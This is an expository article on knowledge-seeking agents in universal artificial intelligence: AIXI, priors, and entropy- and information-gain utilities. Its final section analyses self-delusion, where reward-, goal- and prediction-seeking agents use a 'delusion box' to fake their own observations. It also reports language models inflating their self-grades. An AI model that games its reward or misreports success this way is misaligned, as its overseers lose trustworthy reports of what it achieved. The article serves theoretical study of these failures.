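# Knowledge-seeking agents in universal artificial intelligence and their resistance to self-delusion

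## What is a universal agent, and how can its goal be replaced?

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealised artificial agent whose only aim is to learn about its environment. The idea belongs to universal artificial intelligence, the theoretical study of agents with unlimited computing power and almost no built-in assumptions about their world. The best-known of these agents is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and which plans for the greatest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that plans in the same way but pursues knowledge instead. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) argued that a reward-seeking agent with a device for faking its own observations will go on using it indefinitely, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for it.

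Whether that argument works depends on how these agents form beliefs, how they plan, and what changes when someone swaps one goal for another.

### Actions, observations and environments

At each step, the agent chooses an action and the environment then returns an observation, which for AIXI includes a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

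An environment can be written as a program or as a probability distribution. The program takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations. It is consistent with a history if, given the actions in that history, it prints exactly the observations in it. The distribution assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. A deterministic program is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Only the second form can describe dice, static and other noise.

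Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) makes three assumptions that the universal setting drops. As Aslanides, Leike and Hutter explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), these are that the agent sees the full state of its world, that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the world is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can recover from any mistake. Without these assumptions, an agent must reason from its whole history, and it may fall into traps it cannot escape.

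### Beliefs: the mixture and the universal prior

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It keeps a list of candidates, gives each a weight that expresses its degree of belief, and predicts with the weighted average of them all. This average is the mixture, usually written ξ:

ξ(o) = Σ w(ν) · ν(o)

where ν runs over the candidate environments, w(ν) is the weight of ν, and ν(o) is the probability that ν assigns to the observation o.

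Suppose there are only two candidate environments, A and B, each with weight 1/2, and a button that sometimes lights a lamp. A press lights the lamp with probability 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, so the mixture gives light a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The agent presses the button and the lamp lights. Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the result, then divides by the mixture's probability. A's weight rises to 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64, and B's falls to about 0.36, so the agent expects light on the next press with probability of about 0.76. If the lamp had stayed dark, A's weight would have fallen to 0.05/0.3, or 1/6, and B's would have risen to 5/6. When the environments are deterministic programs, any program that predicted a different result drops to zero, and its weight goes to the remaining programs in proportion to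 their own.

Two measures from information theory quantify such changes. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), measures how much a distribution p differs from a distribution q, and is zero only when the two are identical. Seeing the lamp dark changes the agent's weights from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/6, 5/6), and the divergence of the new weights from the old is 0.35 bits. Seeing it lit, which the agent considered more likely, would have produced a divergence of only 0.06 bits.

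A universal agent starts with every computable environment as a candidate, and its initial weights are a universal prior, which gives each environment some weight above zero. In the version that Ring and Orseau use for AIXI, a program q of length |q| bits receives the weight 2^(−|q|), so a program ten bits longer than another begins with about a thousandth of its weight. The scheme goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s and formalizes a preference for simple explanations. Program length depends on the programming language (in the theory, on the choice of a universal Turing machine). This choice matters a great deal when the predictor also acts, but hardly matters for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine alters the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

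### AIXI as an ideal

AIXI combines the universal prior with exhaustive planning. It plans backwards from the last step it cares about, finding the action with the highest expected reward for every history that could have arisen by then. One step earlier, it averages those expected rewards over the possible observations, using the mixture's probabilities, and again picks the best action. It repeats this back to the present. The probabilities at each imagined step are conditioned on what the agent would have seen by then, so the plan accounts for what the agent would learn. AIXI may therefore choose an action with low immediate reward if its result would let the agent choose better later.

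No computer can run this procedure. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choices. A version that comes within a small margin ε of the best expected reward is limit computable, but the program may give no sign of when its guesses have settled. Ring and Orseau argue that incomputable agents are still worth studying because only they are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and this guarantee is useful for discussing the limits of computable agents.

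In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Orseau, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence, but they acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and current practice. Some algorithms approach AIXI as computing power grows, but they remain impractical. The report compares the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build an engine. It also describes a defect in the theory itself. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so it cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues credit Meulemans and colleagues (2025) with an extension that addresses this, in which agents reason about worlds that contain other universal agents.

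### Changing the utility and nothing else

Nothing in AIXI's planning requires that the quantity it maximises be a reward. Ring and Orseau make this explicit with an agent in three equations:

(1) next action = argmaxₐ v(ha)

(2) v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

(3) v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

Here h is a history of length |h|, ha is that history with the action a added, hao is ha with the observation o added, and t is the step at which the agent is choosing. In equation (1), the agent selects the action with the highest value. Equation (2) defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories that could result, weighted by the probability of each observation under the agent's beliefs. Equation (3) defines the value of a history as its utility plus the value of the best next action. Equations (2) and (3) are defined in terms of each other, so expanding them step by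 step into the future gives the backward calculation described above.

A prior ρ, a horizon function w and a utility function u, together with the available actions and observations, completely define the agent. The prior represents the agent's initial beliefs; for a history h, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all programs consistent with h. The horizon function sets how much the utility at a future step k counts when the agent chooses at step t. The utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history. In AIXI, u(h) is the latest reward and ρ gives each program q the weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length.

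Ring and Orseau define four agents by changing u and choosing a suitable horizon function for each. The reward-seeking agent's utility is the reward it just received, and it weights every step up to a fixed distance m equally. The goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 at the moment its observations satisfy some goal and 0 otherwise, and its horizon function halves with every step of delay, so it prefers to reach the goal sooner. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises as the total prior weight of the programs consistent with its history falls, and it counts only the utility m steps ahead.

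Replacing only an agent's utility function can change what it does. For example, an agent might have two buttons and consider two environments possible. The left button gives a reward of 1 in both environments. The right button gives no reward, but it lights a lamp in the first environment and leaves it dark in the second. An agent that looks one step ahead and values reward presses left. If its utility instead counts the environments ruled out, while its prior and planning stay the same, it presses right. The two agents have the same intelligence in the sense that they have the same beliefs and are equally good at foreseeing the results of their actions, though they would perform very differently on a test scored by reward.

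The one restriction on the agent's goal is that utility must be a function of the history of its actions and observations. The agent knows the world only through this history, so it cannot value a state of the world directly. Anything that lets the agent write its own observations, such as the delusion box that Ring and Orseau place in the environment, therefore lets it influence its utility.

### Two complaints about AIXI

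Orseau had two reasons for wanting an agent without rewards, and the first concerns exploration. An agent that begins in ignorance cannot be expected to act perfectly from the start, but one might hope that it will do so eventually. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two forms of that hope. Write best(t) for the value, from step t onwards, of the policy that is optimal in the true environment, and own(t) for the value of the agent's policy from the same history. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between them to vanish in every environment of the class under study. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap vanish:

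(1/n) · Σ [best(t) − own(t)] → 0 as n → ∞, summing over t = 1, …, n.

A weakly optimal agent may make infinitely many mistakes, provided that they become rare enough. Both standards are more lenient than they look because they compare policies starting from the agent's actual history. An agent that has entered an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better from there.

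Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that it does not, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A small example, loosely modelled on the environments in Lattimore and Hutter's proofs, shows how this can happen. An agent can play "up" or "down" and counts rewards over the next eleven steps. Up always gives a reward of 1/2. Down gives nothing, but in one of the two candidate environments, to which the agent assigns probability p, it unlocks a reward of 1 on every later step. Playing up eleven times yields 5.5. Playing down once, then choosing the best action given the result, has an expected value of 10p + 5(1 −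 p), or 5 + 5p, which exceeds 5.5 only if p is above 0.1. Suppose p is 0.08. The agent plays up and receives 1/2, which would happen in either environment, so p stays at 0.08 and the agent faces the same choice with the same beliefs at the next step. It will never play down. If down would have unlocked the higher reward, the agent receives 1/2 per step forever when it could have had 1 on every step after the first, even though each choice was correct given its beliefs. A longer horizon lowers the threshold for p but doesn't remove it.

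The prior can make this much worse. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior by choosing any computable policy, however poor, and giving a large weight to an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. An agent that follows the policy never collects evidence against this environment. With their parameter ε at 0.1 and values on a scale from 0 to 1, the environment keeps a weight of about 0.91, so deviating can be worth at most about 0.09, and the agent stays with the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should count as unnatural,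 but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine.

AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the true value, but AIXI may not learn the consequences of actions it never takes. The later information-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) does learn to predict those consequences.

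This need not be a fault in AIXI. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI implicitly resolves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough. That is compatible with Orseau's theorem, because AIXI maximises expected reward under its prior, while the theorem concerns its performance in the particular environment it is in. Lattimore's BayesExp agent, which interrupts AIXI's behaviour with bursts of information-seeking, attains weak optimality, but Leike and Hutter object that it must take actions it knows will very likely be harmful or dangerous. Strong optimality is harder to attain, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that, with a computable discount function, no policy that is a fixed function of the history can attain it, even in deterministic computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal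 Agent In General Environments*, later showed that an agent with a bounded horizon can attain it in all computable probabilistic environments. Their agent explores at random, so the earlier proof does not apply to it.

Orseau's second complaint is that some "teacher", as he puts it, has to hand out the rewards and thereby define the task. He concludes that AIXI is not a fully autonomous agent, and the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), adds that AIXI is arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. The designer of a knowledge-seeking agent also has to choose its utility function, but only once, and the agent can then compute its utility from its own history and prior without outside evaluation. Orseau describes this agent as halfway between Solomonoff's method, which predicts but never acts, and AIXI, which acts for a reward that someone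 else must supply.

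## How is seeking knowledge written as a utility function?

A universal agent can only value its history, so to make it seek knowledge, a designer must express knowledge as a number the agent can compute from its actions, observations and prior. There are three main proposals for such a knowledge-seeking agent (KSA). Square-KSA gives a history a higher score the lower its probability under the mixture. Shannon-KSA uses the logarithm of that probability. KL-KSA (for Kullback-Leibler) measures how much the history changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. The first two are called entropy-seeking agents, and KL-KSA is called an information-seeking agent. The two types behave similarly in deterministic environments but quite differently in stochastic ones.

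A toy world illustrates the difference. The agent considers two environments possible, A and B, each with a prior weight of 1/2, and it has three actions. "Probe" returns 0 in A and 1 in B. "Static" returns one of eight symbols, each with probability 1/8. "Box" returns a constant that the agent chose beforehand. Static and box work the same way in both environments, so the agent can find out which one it is in only by using probe.

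### Square-KSA: ruling out environments

Ring and Orseau define the agent of 2011 by the utility

u(h) = −ρ(h)

and a horizon function w(t, k) that equals 1 when k − t = m, for some constant m, and 0 otherwise. As ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs consistent with the history, the utility lies between −1 and 0. Their general framework asks for a number between 0 and 1, but adding 1 to every score would satisfy it without changing any choice.

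The agent can count utility at a single future step because ρ(h) is already a running total. A program that fails to match an observation never becomes consistent again, so ρ(h) at that step reflects every program ruled out by then. Summing utility over all steps would count early eliminations many times and favour quick eliminations over slower but larger ones. The target step also moves forward as time passes, so the agent always works towards what it will know later.

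A low ρ(h) amounts to knowledge because the environments in this setting are deterministic programs, which give every observation a probability of 1 or 0. When the mixture averages these ones and zeros, it adds up the weights of the programs that got everything right:

ξ(h) = Σ w(q), summing over the programs q consistent with h.

The probability of the history therefore equals the total initial weight of the programs consistent with it. If the mixture gave the agent's observations a probability of 1/1024, those observations have ruled out programs with 1023/1024 of the initial weight, and Bayes' rule has multiplied the weight of each remaining program by 1024.

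The total weight of the programs consistent with the agent's history falls, but infinitely many of them always remain, because endlessly many programs agree with any finite history and differ only later. Under the universal prior, a program of length l has weight 2^(−l), and no consistent program can weigh more than the total, ξ(h). So once ξ(h) has fallen to 2^(−n), no program shorter than n bits can reproduce what the agent has seen. Ring and Orseau accordingly describe the agent as trying to maximise the Kolmogorov complexity of what it knows about the environment. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

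The name Square-KSA comes from what happens when the agent takes an average. Suppose that it looks only at the result of its next action. An observation o occurs with probability ρ(o | ha), and its occurrence multiplies ρ(h) by that same probability. The expected utility of the action is therefore

score(a) = −ρ(h) · Σₒ ρ(o | ha)²

At the start of the toy example, ρ(h) is 1. Probe has two possible results with probability 1/2 each, so its score is −(1/4 + 1/4) = −1/2. Static has eight possible results with probability 1/8 each, so it scores −8 × 1/64 = −1/8. Box has one certain result and scores −1, the worst possible score. The agent chooses static, even though its results cannot distinguish environment A from environment B. Each symbol makes the history eight times less probable but eliminates neither environment, because both produce the symbols at random. In Ring and Orseau's setting,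 a symbol cannot make the history less probable without eliminating something, because even a symbol that looks random comes from a deterministic program, and seeing it rules out the programs that would have printed a different one.

Within that setting, Orseau proved that the agent attains strong asymptotic optimality for a class of horizon functions. This standard uses the agent's own utility to compare it with an agent that knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau define the informed agent by replacing ρ with the true environment in the equation that forecasts observations, while keeping ρ in the utility. The informed agent has nothing left to learn, but it still seeks the history that would rule out the most for an observer who started from the prior.

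### Shannon-KSA: counting in bits

Shannon-KSA has the utility

u(h) = −log₂ ξ(h)

The expected value of this quantity over future observations is the entropy of those observations under the mixture. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the definition from Orseau's journal article and writes a policy's value as the entropy of all observations from the present step to a finite lifetime m.

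Taking the logarithm makes scores add across steps, because the mixture's probability for a series of observations is a product of one-step probabilities. A step that scores 3 bits followed by one that scores 1 bit gives a total of 4 bits. In the toy example, probe scores 1 bit, static scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and box scores 0. Shannon-KSA ranks the actions in the same order as Square-KSA, with static first.

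The two agents can disagree even in deterministic environments. When ξ(h) falls from 1/2 to 1/4, Square-KSA gains 1/4, but it gains less than 0.0005 from a fall from 1/1024 to 1/2048. Shannon-KSA gains one bit from either. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on a software implementation of these agents, plots one utility against the other. Suppose that a first test splits the weight of the environments in half. A second test gives one result in environments that hold 3/4 of the weight, and divides the remaining quarter evenly among sixteen other results. The tests score −0.5 and about −0.57 for Square-KSA, which picks the first. They score 1 bit and about 1.81 bits for Shannon-KSA, which picks the second. Each choice is correct under the agent's own utility, because Square-KSA minimises the weight that it expects to survive, while Shannon-KSA will accept a probable uninformative result for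 a one in four chance of a very informative one.

The universal mixture adds a complication. Some programs stop, or go on computing forever without printing their next observation, and as a result the probabilities of the possible next observations can sum to less than 1. Leike and Hutter show with a small example how this misleads an entropy-seeking agent. There are two equally likely environments and two actions. The first action returns 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, but in each case only with probability 0.1, and otherwise the environment ends. The second action returns 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments, and otherwise the environment ends there too. The scores are

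first action: −2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.43 bits

second action: −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5 bits

The agent takes the second action, from which it can learn nothing. That action's score comes entirely from the chance that no observation arrives. Leike and Hutter therefore normalise the mixture by rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1. The first action then scores 1 bit and the second scores 0.

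### KL-KSA: moving the agent's beliefs

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed KL-KSA for environments that involve chance. For a single action a after history h, its score is the expected information gain

IG(a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · Σₒ ν(o | ha) · log₂ [ν(o | ha) / ξ(o | ha)]

where w(ν | h) is the agent's current belief in environment ν. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of that environment's prediction from the mixture's prediction, and the outer sum averages it over the candidates. An action scores well when the candidates disagree about its result, because then none of them looks much like the average of them all. For a longer plan, the same formula applies to whole sequences of observations up to the agent's lifetime.

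The formula compares predictions and also measures a change of belief. The fraction inside the logarithm is the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of ν after the agent sees o. The score therefore equals the divergence of the agent's new weights from its old ones, averaged over the observations it might make.

Splitting the logarithm of the fraction gives a form that is easier to calculate with. Leaving h and a out of the notation,

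IG = Σ_ν w(ν) Σₒ ν(o) log₂ ν(o) − Σ_ν w(ν) Σₒ ν(o) log₂ ξ(o)

Before the minus sign stands the average entropy of the candidates' predictions, taken negatively. After it, log₂ ξ(o) does not depend on ν, so one can sum over the environments first. That sum, Σ_ν w(ν) ν(o), is ξ(o) by the definition of the mixture, which leaves Σₒ ξ(o) log₂ ξ(o), or minus the entropy of the mixture's prediction. Writing H for entropy, the result is

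IG = H(ξ) − Σ_ν w(ν) · H(ν)

Shannon-KSA maximises the entropy H(ξ). KL-KSA maximises H(ξ) minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew which environment it was in. In a class of deterministic environments, no uncertainty would remain, so the two agents maximise the same quantity.

For probe, the mixture's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, while A and B each predict their own result with certainty, so the information gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For static, the predictions of the mixture, A and B all have an entropy of 3 bits, so the gain is 3 − 3 = 0. For box, all three entropies are 0, so the gain is also 0.

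| Action | Square-KSA | Shannon-KSA | KL-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | −1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Static | −1/8 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Box | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Only KL-KSA chooses probe. The other two agents prefer static, and this preference puts them at a greater disadvantage in noisier worlds. Most real observations fall between probe and static. In the earlier lamp example, the mixture's prediction has an entropy of 0.88 bits, while the candidates' own predictions have an average entropy of 0.73 bits. Pressing the button is therefore worth about 0.15 bits to KL-KSA, and the other 0.73 bits are noise.

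### Older roots, and gains over several steps

Information gain was in use long before KL-KSA. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the information in an experiment by how much the experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about an unknown parameter. From the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber developed artificial curiosity, in which a learning system rewards itself for improving its model of the world. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several kinds of intrinsic motivation, lists both KL-KSA and the work of Storck, Schmidhuber and colleagues (1995) as examples of agents that maximise information gain.

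The closest forerunner appeared in the same year as the first knowledge-seeking agent. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, asked how an agent should act to accumulate knowledge as fast as possible, and measured knowledge by the divergence of the agent's updated beliefs from its earlier ones. They showed that the expected gain from an action equals the mutual information between the unknown environment and the coming observation, that is, the amount by which knowing either one would reduce uncertainty about the other. The best plan then follows from a backward calculation like AIXI's:

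value of an action = expected gain now + expected value of the situation it leads to

An agent following this rule will walk down an empty corridor, learning nothing on the way, if there is something to discover at the end. With n possible observations and k actions, the computation needed to plan exactly τ steps ahead grows as (nk)^τ, so Sun and colleagues went on to study approximations in worlds with finitely many states. The 2013 agent allows a far broader class of hypotheses, which can include every computable environment, including stochastic ones.

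Work by Sun and colleagues shows that KL-KSA has a utility function in Ring and Orseau's sense, even though its score seems to depend on the agent's present beliefs as well as on the history that will follow. They prove that information gain is additive in expectation, meaning that what the agent has gained so far plus the expected gain from now until the end equals the expected gain over the whole period. Since the gain so far is fixed when the agent chooses, maximising future gain is equivalent to maximising the expected divergence of its final beliefs from its original prior, and that divergence is a function of the history alone.

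Information gains add up only in expectation. Take an agent that starts with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two environments. A surprising observation moves the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, a gain of 0.74 bits, and another moves them back to 0.9 and 0.1, a gain of 0.53 bits. The gains total 1.27 bits, yet the agent believes what it believed at the start, so the divergence from its prior is zero. Sun and colleagues simulated a learner that drew 1,000 samples to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes. The sum of the one-step gains rose steadily while the divergence from the prior fluctuated, and the two ended up far apart. They conclude that an agent can treat the gains as additive rewards only while it is planning ahead, because gains that have already happened don't add up to a meaningful total.

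The utilities of KL-KSA and Shannon-KSA can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that Ring and Orseau prescribe, because both are measured in bits and have no fixed upper bound. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Orseau's general setting as hinting at a wide class of utility functions without developing it rigorously. The paper gives a formal treatment that includes the square and Shannon agents.

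### How much is there to learn?

Information about which environment the agent is in can run out. Mutual information is symmetric, so the expected gain from an observation is also the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's weights. Write H₀ for the entropy of the prior and Hₖ for the expected entropy of the weights after k steps. The expected gain at step k is then Hₖ₋₁ − Hₖ, and adding up m steps gives

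(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₘ₋₁ − Hₘ) = H₀ − Hₘ ≤ H₀

All the terms between the first and the last cancel, which is the chain rule for mutual information. The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. The agent therefore cannot expect to gain more information than the entropy of its prior, no matter how long it lives or how it acts.

In the toy example, the prior has an entropy of 1 bit, and a single probe removes all of that uncertainty. After that, no action has any value to KL-KSA, including a second probe. Shannon-KSA has no such limit and can collect 3 bits from static at every step, or 300 bits over a hundred steps.

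The bound also implies that an information-seeking agent with finite initial uncertainty must eventually expect to learn little from each step. Expected gains are never negative and their total cannot exceed H₀, so the expected number of steps on which the agent foresees a gain of more than δ bits is at most H₀/δ. With 1 bit of initial uncertainty, the agent foresees a gain of more than 0.01 bits on an average of at most 100 steps. This average is taken over the agent's prior. If the true environment had prior weight w, the limit in that environment could be larger by a factor of up to 1/w, because the agent may have been badly wrong about what to expect.

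All of this assumes that H₀ is finite, but the universal prior has infinite entropy. One way to show this is to start with a simpler, computable prior in which the environments are numbered from 2 upwards and environment n has a weight proportional to 1/(n (log n)²). These weights have a finite sum, but the entropy is a sum of terms roughly proportional to 1/(n log n), which grows without limit. The universal prior gives each environment at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any given computable prior gives it. Since increasing a small weight increases its contribution to the entropy, the universal prior's entropy is also infinite.

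Even if the prior has infinite entropy, the expected information gain from one observation cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible observations, which is 3 bits when there are eight. An agent with a finite lifetime therefore assigns a finite value to every plan, and Leike and Hutter define both the Shannon and the KL agent with such a lifetime. With an infinite horizon, the value can be infinite even in very ordinary worlds. Sun and colleagues consider a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The information an agent can expect from T tosses grows like the logarithm of T, so it has no upper limit.

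Discounting later information gains usually makes their total finite. Sun and colleagues found an exception, a collection of slot machines that grows so fast, with so many possible outcomes per machine, that the total is infinite under any discount. This cannot happen when the set of possible observations is finite and fixed, as it is for Leike and Hutter's agents.

The other remedy is to change the prior. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter define KL-KSA for arbitrary countable classes of environments and arbitrary priors. For the class of all computable stochastic environments, they use a prior "based on" Solomonoff's. This wording leaves room for a slight adjustment that makes the entropy finite. If the shortest program for an environment has n bits, one can divide its weight of 2^(−n) by n and then rescale all the weights to sum to 1. Every environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent still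 rules none out in advance. It starts with somewhat less belief in very complex environments, and the total information it can expect to gain becomes finite.

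## Why do seekers of reward, goals and correct predictions fake their inputs?

A universal agent's utility depends only on its history, so an agent that can write its own observations may be able to raise its utility without achieving anything in the world. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent would probably find a way to do this, since any real-world agent has much control over its immediate surroundings, including whatever carries information to it. They model this opportunity with the delusion box and argue that agents seeking reward, goals or correct predictions would all exploit it.

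### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and the delusion box, a filter through which every observation from that world passes before it reaches the agent. The agent's action at each step also has two parts,

a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩

where d is a program for the box and aᵉ is an action in the inner environment. The inner environment responds to aᵉ with an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

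o = d(oᵉ)

Suppose the inner environment returns a picture of a room and a reward of 0.3. One program would pass both along unchanged. Another would keep the picture but raise the reward to 1. A third would discard both and show a beach. The action aᵉ affects the room as usual, whichever program the agent sends.

The box starts with the identity function, d(oᵉ) = oᵉ, so the agent sees the inner environment as it is until the agent sends a different program. The inner environment cannot read the program, so nothing in it can respond directly to the agent's self-delusion. Nothing can damage the agent or switch it off, so it risks nothing by ignoring the world. Ring and Orseau later drop this last assumption.

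The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts. It treats a world with a box as one of many candidate environments, in which some actions have an odd effect on observations. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored, and that P, the probability it assigns to there being a box, is as high as their arguments need. This is a substantial assumption for a reward seeker, because AIXI can stop exploring and so may never discover the box. The arguments therefore describe what an agent does once it suspects that a box exists, but don't establish whether it will come to suspect this.

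### The reward seeker

Statement 1 in Ring and Orseau's paper is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box to maximise its utility. Its reward is part of its observation, so it can send a program that replaces every reward with 1, the highest possible value. How confident must it be that the box exists? Let r be the average reward per step that it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Its expected reward per step is then

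using the box: at least P · 1

not using it: at most P · r + (1 − P) · 1

The first amount exceeds the second when P > 1/(2 − r). The agent uses the box once P passes 2/3 if honest work earns 0.5 per step, or about 0.91 if it earns 0.9.

These thresholds are upper limits because they assume the worst case for the box, in which trying to use one in a world without it earns nothing and honest work there earns the maximum. If honest work earns r in either kind of world, the agent prefers the box once P exceeds r, so for r = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5 instead of 2/3. An agent that plans ahead may try the box at a much lower P. Suppose it counts rewards over 100 steps, honest work earns 0.5 per step, and a single attempt forfeits one step's reward and reveals whether the box works. The attempt is then worthwhile if P is above about 0.01.

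Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a related result for an agent that knows its options. They assume that an action that fakes the reward is available in every situation and always yields an observed reward of 1, while no action directed at the task yields more than c on average, where c is below 1. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, faking the reward forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working on the task once and then behaving optimally is worth at most c + γ/(1 − γ). Faking is therefore worth more by at least 1 − c, however much the agent values the future. Unlike Ring and Orseau's inequality, the proof covers an agent that does some honest work first and fakes the reward later.

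Africa and Ting also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to perform a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for one-sentence summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by a standard score for summaries, stayed near 0.05. When an external score set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they determined it. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, so faking did not always replace doing the task. The experiment is weak evidence about agents that plan, because training reinforces any grade that earns a high reward, and a model can therefore drift towards high grades without understanding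 the reward channel.

The reward seeker in Ring and Orseau's argument understands what it is doing and, by its own standard, makes no mistake. Aslanides, whose software demonstration includes a tile that lets an agent set every reward it receives to about 10¹⁶, describes this kind of behaviour as almost by definition the rational way to maximise reward. More careful reasoning would not prevent it. A Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-modifying agent, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Ring and Orseau point out that this requirement would not stop the machine from using the box, because using the box increases expected reward.

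### The goal seeker

According to Statement 2, the goal-seeking agent, for which each step of delay halves the value of success, will also use the box. Success depends only on the agent's observations, not on the actions that led to them, so a faked success counts as much as a real one.

Let f be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and n the number of steps that the agent needs to reach it in the inner environment. Programming the box to print the string is worth at least P · 2^(−f), while the real plan is worth at most 2^(−n). The agent therefore uses the box once

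P > 2^(f − n)

Suppose a robot's goal is to see a finished tower in three successive observations, and that achieving this honestly takes eight steps. The threshold is 2^(−5), or about 3%. If the honest plan took twenty steps, the threshold would be 2^(−17), or less than one in 100,000. If it took three, the threshold would be 1 and the robot would have nothing to gain from the box.

The thresholds are low largely because the agent is impatient. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of half, the threshold for the same comparison between three steps and eight would be 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. A patient robot that could try the box for three steps and then build the tower if nothing happened would try the box only if P were above about 0.37. Self-delusion is still attractive to such an agent, but it needs much stronger evidence that a box exists.

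### The prediction seeker

According to Statement 3, the prediction-seeking agent will program the box to produce a sequence it can easily predict, such as endless zeros. Hibbard (2015) explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent does this because the box's output is more predictable than the environment's.

Ring and Orseau's longer argument starts from a limit on prediction errors. The agent always predicts the observation it considers most likely, so any other observation has a probability of at most 1/2. When the agent makes an error, it discards every program that didn't predict what occurred, and these programs hold at least half of the remaining weight. After k errors, the remaining weight is at most 2^(−k). The true environment always remains, so if its initial weight was 2^(−40), the agent can make at most 40 errors in its lifetime.

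Together, the environments that contain a box have more weight than the one true environment, so Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent makes fewer errors learning that there is a box than learning exactly how the world works. Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent switches to predictable inputs and avoids the errors it would have made learning the rest.

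The limit on errors doesn't guarantee this order of events, because an error can also eliminate environments that contain a box. The limit also means that an agent with at most 40 errors ahead of it can gain at most 40 units of utility from the box, and less as it learns to predict the inner environment. The argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that knows about the box but still finds the rest of its world hard to predict.

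The reward seeker's program can change the reward and pass everything else through, so the agent still sees the world and can reason about it as well as before. The prediction seeker and the goal seeker must replace their observations, which leaves them blind to the inner environment. Ring and Orseau compare the use of the box to human drug use, and consider these blinded agents the closer parallel.

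### Statements and arguments

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and their reasoning "arguments" rather than "theorems" and "proofs", though they say they give proofs where possible. Hibbard (2012) writes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments for the first three statements "are not complete proofs though they are written formally".

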